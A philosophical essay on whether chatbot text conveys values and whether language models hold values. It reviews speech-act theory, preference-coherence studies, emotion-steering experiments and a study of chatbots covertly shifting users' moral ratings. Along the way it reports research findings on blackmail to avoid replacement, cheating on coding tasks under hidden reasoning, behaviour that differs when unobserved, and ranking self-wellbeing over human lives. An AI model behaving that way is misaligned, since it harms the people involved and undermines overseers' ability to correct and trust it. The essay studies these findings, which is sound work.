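Stone and Stojnić insist that a sentence can be meaningful even if the system that produced it has not asserted anything. The usual vocabulary for this distinction comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin's *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). Austin divided speech into three parts, which The Conversation's *Teaching chatbots how to do the right thing* summarises as meaning, use and impact. When a friend tells the customer to return the money, the the friend's words have a meaning. The friend is also using them to advise him, which Austin called an illocutionary act. The friend may persuade or shame him into going back to the shop, which Austin called a perlocutionary act. An illocutionary act can succeed even when the perlocutionary act fails. In the example given in *Responsibility for unintended interpretations*, someone who says it is raining has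 told you so even if you leave your umbrella at home.

Inducing a value, like persuading or shaming, means producing an effect on people by speaking. A text conveys a value if readers can recognise that it presents the value as good, and the meaning of the words is often enough for that. People often convey their values by advising, praising or scolding, but a text can convey a value without anyone doing these things. A tea towel printed with "Honesty is the best policy" presents honesty as good, although the factory that made it isn't advising anyone.

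The model's sentence can therefore convey a regard for honesty even if the model cannot give advice. Its ability to give advice matters for other questions, such as whether the customer should rely on the sentence and whether he can hold anyone to it.

### Whether chatbots assert

Philosophers have discussed this question mostly in terms of assertion, the act of putting something forward as true. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) require that a speaker produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and that the people it deals with be able to impose sanctions on it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, because the function of its output is at most to be probable. A model that developers have further trained to give correct answers may meet it.

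Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain what Butlin and Viebahn mean by sanctions. Listeners must keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Models may satisfy the first two conditions, since people learn how far to trust them and training on human ratings changes what they produce. Butlin and Viebahn think models fail the third because they have no interests. They compare models to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report wrong readings. Nobody would say that this thermometer asserts the temperature.

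"You ought to return the money" is a difficult case for both requirements. Developers can check an answer about the capital of Spain, but they have no comparable way to check a moral one, and training a model to win raters' approval is different from training it to be right. Some philosophers also doubt that moral sentences describe anything. The emotivist A. J. Ayer thought they express the speaker's feelings, so on his view a friend who says "You ought to return the money" isn't describing a fact either.

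Butlin and Viebahn suggest that to have interests, a system would probably need to be conscious or to care about something. If so, whether a model can assert depends partly on whether it cares about anything. The claim that models don't assert then can't prove that they hold no values, because the proof would assume part of its conclusion.

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025), Almotahari argues that assertion requires a kind of respect. Cooperative speakers care about getting things right for their listeners, and in a shared activity such respect calls for respect in return. Someone who takes it and gives nothing back is "mooching". Almotahari argues that people don't owe language models this respect, so the models can't be showing it to people. They may transmit knowledge as a reliable clock does, without giving anyone their word. This is an attractive account of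 what people want from a moral adviser, since a friend who says "you ought to" has normally thought about the listener's situation. But anyone who is unsure whether models deserve moral consideration should be equally unsure of the conclusion.

Williams and Bayne take a middle position. Chatbots have the function of informing people, they switch between stating facts and making up stories, and they defend or withdraw what they have said when someone challenges them. On the other side, critics object that chatbots:

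- do not understand their words;
- lack beliefs and intentions;
- cannot keep track of what listeners think;
- stand outside the norms that govern assertion.

Williams and Bayne reply that most of these abilities come in degrees. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day is not clearly asserting that she went to the zoo, but she is developing the ability to do so. They call such speakers "proto-asserters" and include chatbots among them, though chatbots have a different mix of abilities from toddlers.

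Part of their evidence comes from inside the models. Researchers found patterns of activity in two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true, and shifting this activity made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. That looks somewhat like belief, but the statements were factual, and the result may not carry over to right and wrong. Williams and Bayne suggest that moral concepts such as "wrong" depend less on the senses than "red" does, which would make them easier to learn from text. Calling the model's answer a proto-assertion is probably accurate, but less useful to the customer, who wants to know whether he can hold the model to what it said.

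### Asserting for someone else

Perhaps a person or company makes the assertion through the model. Philip Nickel proposed this in 2013 with the example of a father who makes a request through his eight-year-old daughter by sending her to buy flour. Green and Michel apply the idea to a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and takes responsibility for every fine it issues. If the customer had received his answer from the shop's own chatbot, it would be natural to say that the shop had asked for its money back.

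A general-purpose chatbot has no such person behind it. Nobody at the company that made it has a view about these twenty pounds or has agreed in advance to endorse whatever it says about them. A user can still adopt the words afterwards. If the customer's sister copies the model's sentence into a message to him, she has advised him. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, similarly treats generated text as mostly fictitious until people take it up and use it.

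Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, thinks that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but "fictionally meaningful", because people treat the chatbot as a character in a game of make-believe. An object can serve as a prop in such a game whatever its maker intended, so an actor can use a banana as the knife that stabs Caesar. Mallory borrows an example from the philosopher Kendall Walton, in which cracks in a rock spell out the beginning of a story about three bears. Knapp and Michaels would deny that the cracks mean anything, but readers could still enjoy the story and find it suspenseful while knowing that nobody wrote it.

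Make-believe can also teach people about the real world. Imagining Italy as a boot helps people remember that the town of Crotone is on its arch. The customer might likewise imagine an adviser and understand his own situation better as a result. Mallory uses this account to defend the secretary of Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. She asked Weizenbaum to leave the room while she talked to it, and he thought that such programs could induce delusions. Mallory argues that she may have just been playing along.

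Williams and Bayne object that Mallory sees no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator as speakers and treats the chatbot as merely a better prop. Advice creates a further difficulty. The customer who imagines an adviser may be playing a game, but if he goes back to the shop he hands over real money, so he needs a reason that still holds outside the game.

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr considers what happens when a chatbot's words turn out to be wrong. Someone who tells a friend that a bank opens on Sundays owes the truth to that friend, not to the public at large. Löhr imagines a future home assistant that fails to turn the oven on at six as its owner asked. Amazon would have to answer for a defective product, but the assistant is working as designed and still learning, and Amazon never told the owner that dinner would be hot. Löhr concludes that this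 leaves a gap, with no speaker to hold responsible. We can either extend the idea of responsibility to chatbots or deny that they speak. Löhr prefers the first option because the second would leave us with no language for what chatbots do.

That is too pessimistic about the second option, since Stone and Stojnić's account lets us describe the output as a meaningful sentence, true or false, that nobody has asserted. The device in the example also keeps learning after it is sold, whereas many chatbots have fixed parameters in ordinary use, so their developers have more chance to test them. But the gap seems real for particular pieces of moral advice. If the customer returns the money and the manager accuses him of stealing it, there may be nobody who owes him an explanation of why he should have returned it.

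### Insincere, or not speaking at all

A speaker can make a promise or an assertion without meaning it. Someone who promises to repay a loan with no intention of doing so has still made a promise, which is why the lender can hold them to it. Austin called this an abuse of the procedure, in which the speaker performs the act but the act is hollow. He contrasted it with a misfire, in which the speaker performs no act, as when a passer-by with no authority smashes a bottle against a ship and announces its name. John Searle later called the state of mind that belongs with each act its sincerity condition. For a promise it is the intention to keep it, and for an assertion it is belief.

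If the cynic from the first section tells the customer that he ought to return the money, while thinking that only a fool would, his advice is insincere. It is less clear that the model could give insincere advice. If lacking the right state of mind were enough for insincerity, a talking clock would be insincere whenever it announced the time. An insincere speaker seems to need beliefs or feelings that their words could have matched. Williams and Bayne quote Bernard Williams, who thought assertion involves "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe". On that view, a speaker with no attitudes can't be sincere or insincere, and its advice would be a misfire.

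The cynic is therefore a good precedent for conveying a value without holding it, but a poor one for giving advice without holding any attitudes. In the first section, a defender of the argument replied that the cynic at least cares about something. This reply has some force when applied to advice, because whether something counts as advice depends partly on the adviser's state of mind. It has much less force when applied to conveying a value, which depends on what readers can recognise in the text.

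Whether models have any attitudes is partly an empirical question. If a model has states that work somewhat like beliefs, as the experiments on the LLaMA models suggest, its output could conflict with those states, which would be closer to insincerity than anything a talking clock can do.

Some kinds of speech also depend on sincerity more than others. *Beyond bullshit* argues that chatbots can't offer more than rote apologies, because an apology requires an agent with capacities that chatbots lack. An apology loses much of its value if the speaker regrets nothing, but directions to the station still work if the stranger giving them is bored. "You ought to return the money" is more like directions, because the reasons for returning it don't depend on the adviser. "I would be ashamed to keep it" is more like an apology. If the model feels no shame, that sentence misleads the person being advised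 about where the advice comes from, even if the advice is good.

### A teacher who does not believe the lesson

In *Learning from Words* (2008), the philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes a creationist teacher called Stella. Stella thinks a teacher has a duty to present what the evidence best supports, so she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The pupils believe her and come to know it, though Stella does not know it herself because she does not believe it. Lackey concludes that listeners depend on the reliability of what a speaker says, and that the speaker's own belief is not essential.

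Learning from a chatbot looks similar to learning from Stella, although Stella certainly asserts what she teaches. Hattiangadi and Schoubye note that if models assert nothing, their outputs are not testimony, and philosophers need another explanation of how people learn from them. Mallory speaks of "quasi-testimony". Whatever the explanation, someone who asks the voice assistant Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets the answer "Ouagadougou" has learned what the capital is.

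Values are harder to pass on than beliefs. An ethics teacher who thought honesty was foolish could, like Stella, lead a class to believe that honesty is good. But that belief need not affect what a pupil feels or does, just as Zhang's music lover is unaffected by believing that death metal is good of its kind.

A hypocritical parent can plausibly pass on a value he does not hold. A father might keep the extra money when a cashier gives him too much change and nobody will notice, yet tell his daughter never to do this. He praises her when she hands back a coin and explains that the cashier may have to make up the loss. She grows up unable to keep other people's money without feeling ashamed.

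But his statement that honesty matters was only part of what influenced her. She also practised, he praised her, and she came to see what was at stake for the cashier. He could also watch her for years and correct her, which a chatbot can't do in one reply. Experiments are needed to show whether text has lasting effects on its own. If she discovered that he didn't mean what he said, she might decide that honesty is only something adults talk about. Stella's pupils would be better off if they discovered her beliefs, because they could still look at the fossils.

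Biologists who believed in evolution wrote Stella's sources, and the father repeats what people who cared about honesty once taught him. The two cases therefore show only that the last person in the chain can lack the belief or value, and someone earlier may still need to hold it. The cases still cover the model, because many of the people whose writing it learned from cared about honesty.

### Reasons and deference

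Some philosophers doubt that people should take moral views on trust, even from a sincere speaker. In "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009), Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she accepts this. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that it is wrong. But Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain in her own words why it is wrong and to work out what to think about similar cases. If she gives up meat only because her friend said eating it was wrong, she is not acting for the reasons that make giving it up right.

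Sarah McGrath discusses the same unease in "The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference" (2009). It seems odd to know all the relevant facts about farming and then rely on someone else for the verdict that eating meat is wrong. This is puzzling for anyone who thinks there are moral facts, because people routinely trust experts, and even strangers giving directions, about other kinds of fact. McGrath has also pointed out that moral experts are hard to identify. We can check a forecaster's predictions against the weather, but we can check a moral adviser only against our own moral views.

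These doubts apply to human advisers too, so they don't show that models are uniquely unsuited to giving moral advice. But they suggest that the form of the advice matters. A customer who is told only "You ought to return the money" has to defer to the model if he accepts it. If he is also told that the cashier may have to make up the shortfall from her wages, and is asked how he would feel in her place, he has a reason he can assess for himself. The reason is no weaker because a model produced it, just as the fossil evidence is no weaker because Stella rejects the conclusion it supports.

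Giving reasons reduces how much the customer has to take on trust, but he still has to trust the model about the facts. A chatbot that invented lines from Guinzburg's essays could invent a rule about wages too, though he can check the rule with the shop. A reply can also steer him by which reasons it includes, as the two bakery stories steered their readers by which details they included.

If he simply defers, the nature of the speaker matters much more. He needs reasons to think the speaker is reliable about right and wrong, and McGrath's difficulty makes those hard to find. A friend will also take responsibility for the advice, and knows him well enough to notice if it doesn't suit his case.

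Several of the philosophers Zhang discusses think that whether a value is someone's own depends on whether he can examine it. If they are right, the difference also affects whether any value the customer acquires is his own. If he returns the money because he thinks the cashier's wages will be docked, and later learns that the shop never docks anyone's pay, he can ask himself whether he would still return it. He has little to examine if he merely obeyed. Deference can still be how someone starts to acquire a value, as it is for most children. A customer who returns the money because he was told to may see how relieved the cashier is and do it without being told the next time.

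Stories depend even less on trust in a speaker. The novelist who writes about the honest shopkeeper doesn't assert that he exists or order anyone to copy him. Readers judge the shopkeeper's actions for themselves, and they would do the same if a model had written the story. So a model that can't assert anything is at less of a disadvantage writing the shopkeeper's story than telling the customer what to do.

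## Whether language models hold values of their own

Suppose a customer complains that he overpaid for a lamp, and the shop owner, who knows he is right, asks a language model to draft a reply denying it. The model declines, offers to write an honest reply instead, and adds that honesty matters to it. If honesty does matter to it, the premise that language models hold no values is false.

Whether language models hold values of their own depends partly on what it takes to hold a value. A system might need consistent preferences, inner states that steer its behaviour, goals that help explain what it does, a character, or something at stake. Researchers and philosophers have applied each of these standards to language models, with different results.

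### Consistent preferences

By the least demanding standard, a system holds values if its choices fit a single stable ranking of outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models against this standard. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They also swapped the order in case a model favoured the first option.

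They call preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive. Complete preferences cover any two outcomes, even if the model is indifferent between them. Transitive preferences don't go round in circles, so a model that prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*. Because answers vary from one attempt to the next, the researchers gave each outcome a spread of utilities instead of a single number. If *x* has average utility *m* and variance *v*, and *y* has average *n* and variance *w*, the model should choose *x* with probability

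Φ((*m* − *n*) / √(*v* + *w*)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the averages are the same. With averages of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose *x* about 84 percent of the time. If one set of utilities predicts a model's choices well, those choices fit one ranking.

In tests by Mazeika and colleagues, larger models' choices between outcomes fit a single ranking more closely. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes produced circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. When the prompt was an open question, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, these models' answers matched their highest-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time. Some rankings were ones no developer would have wanted. GPT-4o's choices valued one Japanese life at roughly ten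 American lives, and placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model's answers may contradict such preferences when someone asks about them directly, so the preferences aren't just repeated approved opinions.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that a ranking is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices. They tested whether the ranking carries over to new choices. If a model would rather a country had a fairly free press than a new national park, for example, it should also choose a completely free press over the park. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study, produced seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

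On average, the models passed 59.5 percent of the time. Ajayi and colleagues tested several models both with and without time to reason before answering:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

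Reasoning helped five of these six models, and the largest GPT-5.4 model was less consistent than the mid-sized one. The models did worst on religion and personal freedom, topics on which the people who wrote their training text also disagree. But the test is strict, because a single small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure. A steadily rising curve fitted most of the results closely, and when the researchers asked models to compare two versions of the same outcome, the models picked the better one 97.3 percent of the time. The models therefore have rough preferences that usually favor better outcomes but are often inconsistent in detail.

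A model's choices also depend on what it is writing. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no writing task at all. The broad rankings of outcomes stayed the same, but the rate at which a model traded one outcome for another, such as lives in two regions, changed by a median factor of 2.47. Rewording the question had far less effect. Similarly, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no reliable change in four models' choices about what to deal with first when 262 prompts were reworded. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, moral verdicts were fairly stable under surface changes to a story but shifted a lot when the researchers changed its point of view.

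A sceptic can argue that people who value honesty don't value it less when they write a video script. A believer can reply that the models were choosing what the script should contain, much as a cynical writer chooses what a magazine will buy. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the earlier evidence for values, because a bare choice between "A" and "B" is also a task. Trhlik and colleagues found that the models' answers without a writing task were also distinctive, not an average of their answers with one.

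*Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by the AI ethics research group MINT, describes an experiment on GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both now old models. The moral principles that these models endorsed explained between 1 and 10 percent of the variation in their judgements of particular cases. For people the figure was 17 to 38 percent, so their principles also left most of the variation unexplained.

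### Whether the preferences motivate anything

People who value something usually put effort into it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven models had consistent rankings. They then asked the models for essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund some outcome if the work won a competition. Other models judged the work without knowing what the sponsor had offered.

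| First version of the request | Second version | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| Winning funds an outcome the model ranks high | Winning funds one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do well | No such urging | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Winning funds something harmful | No sponsor | 40.5% |

The models could clearly produce better work, but they didn't do so for outcomes they ranked highly. This is good evidence that ranking an outcome highly isn't enough to show that a model is motivated to bring it about. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites other studies that found a gap between the values models state and the actions they choose.

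A conscientious translator can have values and still do her best whatever her client plans to do with the fee. She might also do worse work, or refuse, if the client were funding something cruel. The drop in the quality of the models' work for harmful causes looks somewhat similar. But Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the drop could be a trained reaction to certain words rather than a concern about harm.

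### Inner states that steer behaviour

A ranking can summarise a model's choices even if nothing inside the model corresponds to it. A stricter standard for holding values requires an inner state that represents what the system cares about and helps cause its choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that a simple program could use a model's internal activity to predict the utilities inferred from its choices, and that it did so better for larger models. But activity that predicts a choice may not cause it, so researchers also have to change the activity and check whether the choices change.

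Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this with emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method had four steps:

1. They had the model write stories about characters who feel each of 171 emotions, with 1,200 stories for each emotion.
2. They fed the stories back through the model, recorded its internal activity, and worked out what distinguished each emotion from the rest. They call the result an emotion vector.
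3. They checked the vectors on other text. When a user reported taking a painkiller, for example, raising the dose to a dangerous level strengthened "afraid" and weakened "calm", though little in the message had changed except a number.
4. They "steered" the model by adding a vector to its internal activity and observing what it then did.

In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and scored each activity with a chess-style rating, which gives more points for beating strong rivals. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

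In another test, the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned of an executive's affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive 22 percent of the time. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that strengthening "desperate" while suppressing "calm" raised this to 72 percent, and steering the other way reduced it to zero. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, says the released version rarely blackmails anyone. It also describes coding tasks in which strengthening "desperate" made the model cheat more, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. In those cases, an inner state influenced the text, but the text did not express it.

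Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" but don't claim that the model feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross think even this term goes too far. Human fear lasts for an episode, during which it narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. The model's computation, by contrast, keeps the same structure whichever vector is active. They also point out that brain activity during a given emotion varies across people and occasions, so a single consistent "afraid" pattern looks more like knowledge of the word's meaning than like fear.

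Goldenberg and Gross's point about reorganisation is stronger than their point about brains. If a model had emotions, they needn't vary as human ones do, and Goldenberg and Gross accept that an emotion could exist in something very unlike a body. The patterns also affect the model's behaviour, since changing them in the steering experiments changed what it chose. But it is uncertain whose emotions they represent. They mostly track the emotion that matters for the next few words, and the researchers found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity. When Claude writes about a guilty shopkeeper, a "guilty" pattern may be active because the shopkeeper is guilty.

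Emotions are also not values. A similar study of honesty would have to find a pattern that represents honesty and show that it influences the model's choices in many unrelated situations, including ones where honesty has drawbacks. The emotion study suggests that such research is feasible, but it doesn't show that models value honesty.

### Values as explanations

According to interpretationism, a view associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs and desires, whatever its inner workings, if its behaviour is complex enough and they best explain it. By this standard, a model that refuses to write a dishonest letter values honesty if we can explain and predict much of what it does by supposing so.

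In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) apply this view and others to language models. They argue that models represent the world, and one example is a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A second program could use the model's internal activity to classify each square as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. But a system can represent a board without wanting to win, so they also ask whether models have stable tendencies to act.

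Coding agents are the best evidence that language models hold values of their own. These models can run programs and edit files. They break a large task into parts, test their work and change the plan when something fails, so it is natural to say that such an agent wants the program to work. But the user chose that goal, the agent usually starts the next session with no memory of it, and its behaviour comes from a mixture of training stages and instructions that may not add up to one set of desires.

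Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat, because small changes in a prompt can change what a model does. They reply that perhaps each conversation involves a different agent with its own desires, or perhaps a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the varied behaviour. Both replies work better for desires than for values. A regard for honesty that lasts for one conversation hardly guides the system's choices over time. If the goal is to please the user, the model should have written the shop owner's letter. Its refusal counts against that explanation, unless it had learned that refusing such requests usually pleases the people who rate its answers.

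Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open. They think it will be easier to answer on theories that require inner representations with the right causal role, because researchers can look inside a model far more easily than inside a brain.

### Character

A person can refuse to lie once for many reasons, so a more demanding standard asks about the character behind the refusal. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, draws on Aristotle's idea that virtue involves settled ways of feeling as well as acting. Zare argues that a system needs three things before it can have a character in this sense:

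- **Bodily regulation.** Some condition of the system, such as its battery level, must affect whether it can keep going, and must change what it attends to and does without anyone having to describe the condition in words.
- **Continuity over time.** Past events must change how the system judges new ones, as repeated kindness can make someone grateful. Looking up a record of an earlier conversation isn't enough.
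- **A self-model tied to lasting values.** The system must keep track of its own abilities, history and commitments, and its values must hold steady when the prompt changes.

Zare thinks current language models have functional emotions but fall short on all three conditions. Zare cites some supporting evidence from a 2024 experiment by Kovač and colleagues, in which models' rankings of values became less stable as conversations got longer.

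The bodily condition is the hardest of Zare's three conditions to accept. If a state matters because of its role, it is unclear why a sufficiently important piece of text couldn't play the same role as a low battery. Zare replies that a system can ignore or contradict a sentence about its battery, whereas an empty battery stops it. Text that constrained a system just as firmly would meet the condition. This explains well why hunger matters to an animal, but it is less clear why caring about honesty should require such a constraint. Zare's continuity condition may also be too strict. Someone with severe amnesia can't build up new memories of kindness, yet may still be kind and truthful, though Zare could answer that this person's character formed before the amnesia. Zare acknowledges arguing for the three conditions without proving that they are necessary.

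Zare's criteria for when a disposition counts as a value are useful even to someone who rejects the bodily condition. The disposition should influence what the system notices, plans and does despite superficial changes in the situation. It should also persist when nobody is there to approve, and fit with the system's other commitments. A model that holds the value should therefore still refuse if the owner calls the letter a "template", if no developer will see the exchange, or if refusing means failing at the task.

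Good behaviour during a test can't establish that a language model holds values of its own. The same refusal might come from a regard for honesty, a habit triggered by certain words, or a strategy for passing tests. Zare cites experiments in which hidden harmful behaviour survived safety training, and in which a model behaved differently when it inferred that nobody was watching. Zare proposes temporarily disturbing a model's inner states and checking whether it returns to appropriate behaviour afterwards. Its recovery would be compared with that of a second model that behaves identically in ordinary tests but learned to do so in a different way. If both recover in the same way, the test has failed to distinguish them. Even a clear recovery would show only that the model's disposition is stable, which a bad disposition can also be.

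### Something at stake

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* links values to a system's own survival. A bacterium changes direction when the food around it runs low, and an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. Natural selection removed organisms that were bad at telling what helped them from what harmed them, so the survivors have standards of good and bad built in. Language models don't maintain themselves this way. If the power fails, the model stops and does nothing to restore power. The paper concludes that models have "acquired preferences" and lack "inherent values".

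This view explains why the model's remark about honesty sounds hollow to many people. If the shop owner sends the dishonest letter, he may lose a customer or lie awake over it, but nothing gets worse for the model.

An account of how values began doesn't settle what counts as a value now. A dying woman with no family can care whether her last letter is truthful, although honesty can no longer help her survive. People also learn much of their regard for honesty from others, as the model did. A defender could reply that human learning builds on inherited capacities for shame and attachment, which give the learned value its force. That is plausible, but then what matters is the capacity to care, and self-maintenance is one possible source of it. The paper also defines values broadly as systematic preferences, so a model with such preferences does have values by that definition, and the paper's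 denial applies only to inherent ones.

The blackmail experiment is not strong evidence that models have a stake in continuing to exist, and neither is Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models ranked large changes to their own preferences lower. Models learn from many stories in which people fight to survive, and the shutdown threatened in the experiment was part of a fictional scenario. Zare suggests a better experiment, which would test whether an agent with a real limit on its number of actions plans differently from one that only reads about such a limit.

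### Values that belong to a role

Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that language models engage in role play. As Ajayi and colleagues summarise it, a model has no single stable identity and can produce a vast number of characters. Post-training makes the helpful assistant the usual one. Sofroniew and colleagues similarly describe the assistant as a character that the model writes about, almost as a novelist would, and Anthropic's summary compares the model to a method actor.

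On this view, the honesty in the model's refusal belongs to the assistant, a character the model plays, much as Hamlet's grief belongs to Hamlet. That would explain why the same model can play a swindler when a user asks. It would also mean that "honesty matters to me" expresses the character's values rather than the model's.

The comparison with actors is imperfect because an actor has values of his own apart from the role, so one who plays an honest man may be dishonest offstage. It is unclear what a model's values apart from any role would be. Zare cites a related argument by Boisseau that imitation requires having some behaviour of one's own to depart from. If the model has no values apart from the assistant role, it isn't insincere as the cynic is, and the remaining question is whether the role itself is stable and influential enough to have values.

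There is some evidence that language models hold values of their own. Ajayi and colleagues cite research linking personas to stable patterns inside models that affect many kinds of behaviour. Zare points out that researchers can strengthen or weaken a model's character traits by adjusting such patterns, and concludes that a persona is more like an adjustable setting than a commitment. But brain injuries and drugs can change people's characters too, and that doesn't show that those people had no character before.

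On the role-play view, when the assistant writes about the honest shopkeeper, the model is playing a role within a role. Anthropic reports that the emotion vectors temporarily follow a story's character and may return to the assistant's emotions when the story ends. So even if the assistant values honesty, the shopkeeper's story doesn't necessarily express the assistant's honesty.

### Whether trained values carry over

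If training produces values, and not just correct answers to familiar questions, its effects should appear in situations it didn't cover. In "Teaching Claude Why" (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues found some evidence of this in older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the model's own misbehaviour to about zero in one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

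This contrast resembles Alison Hills's distinction between accepting that something is wrong and understanding why. The resemblance doesn't prove that the model understands anything, but we would expect better performance in unfamiliar situations if it had acquired something closer to a value.

Mazeika and colleagues also simulated an assembly of citizens using profiles based on American census data, recorded the simulated citizens' preferences, and retrained a model to match them. This reduced the model's political bias, including in new scenarios. Developers can therefore shift a whole pattern of preferences, though preferences that they can replace so easily may not much resemble convictions.

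In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods generalize much better than others. The shop owner's model may therefore refuse to write a dishonest letter and still mislead someone in a setting its developers never thought of.

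### What happens to the premise

There is now good evidence that language models judge and choose in partly stable ways, and that their internal states influence those choices. Holding a value also requires caring about something, and there is much less evidence that models do. The premise that they hold no values is therefore neither proved nor refuted.

Anyone who argues that model text conveys no values because models hold none has to use the same standard for holding a value throughout. If holding a value requires only roughly consistent preferences, many models meet the standard and the premise is false. If it requires a body to maintain, the premise is probably true of today's chatbots, but then it is hard to see why writing a story that favours honesty would require such a body.

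| Standard | Best evidence for believers | Best evidence for sceptics | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent preferences | Mazeika and colleagues found that one ranking predicts most choices, with few circles in large models | Ajayi and colleagues found frequent failures on new versions, and Trhlik and colleagues found large shifts between writing tasks | Models partly meet it |
| Inner states that steer behaviour | Sofroniew and colleagues changed preferences and blackmail rates by steering emotion vectors | Goldenberg and Gross see no lasting reorganisation, and the states may represent a character's emotions | Met for emotion concepts in a limited sense, not yet shown for values |
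| Usefulness in explanation | Agents pursue goals through long tasks and revise failed plans | Users set the goals, and behaviour can change with the prompt | Open |
| Character | Kutasov and colleagues found that some moral training carries over to new situations | Zare finds no bodily regulation, integrated history or lasting self-model | Current models probably fail it, though Zare's conditions may be too strict |
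| Something at stake | Models act to avoid replacement in some fictional scenarios | Models don't maintain themselves, and may have learned such behaviour from human stories | Current models probably fail it, but a value may not require it |

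## What experiments show about readers' values

A model that holds no values could still change its readers' values. Researchers have run several experiments on this kind of influence, instructing the model to persuade people in some but not in others.

The studies measured different things. After reading the story of the honest shopkeeper, someone might support a law that makes shops refund overpayments, which is an opinion. They might say that keeping the note would be very wrong, which is a moral judgement about one act. Or they might hand back a stranger's money months later, when nobody is watching, and act honestly in other situations too. Only the last of these would be good evidence that they had acquired a value.

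### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 53 people recruited through the University of Hong Kong. Each participant read eight short scenes, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, and rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9. After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scene again. The chatbot discussed four of the scenes and tried to change the participant's ratings, but for the other four it chatted about harmless topics such as cats and dogs.

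The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. It had instructions to appear neutral, use questions and comparisons, and never reveal which side it was arguing for. Forty-seven participants rated the scenes again two weeks later.

| What the chatbot did | First rating | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
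| Argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatted about something else (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Psychologists often report such changes as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Here *d* was 0.83 for leniency straight after the conversation and 1.05 two weeks later. For strictness it was 1.58 and then more than 2 (the paper gives both 2.07 and 2.27). The second and third ratings did not differ significantly, so although Teng and colleagues say the effect grew stronger, it is safer to say that the ratings stayed about the same over those two weeks.

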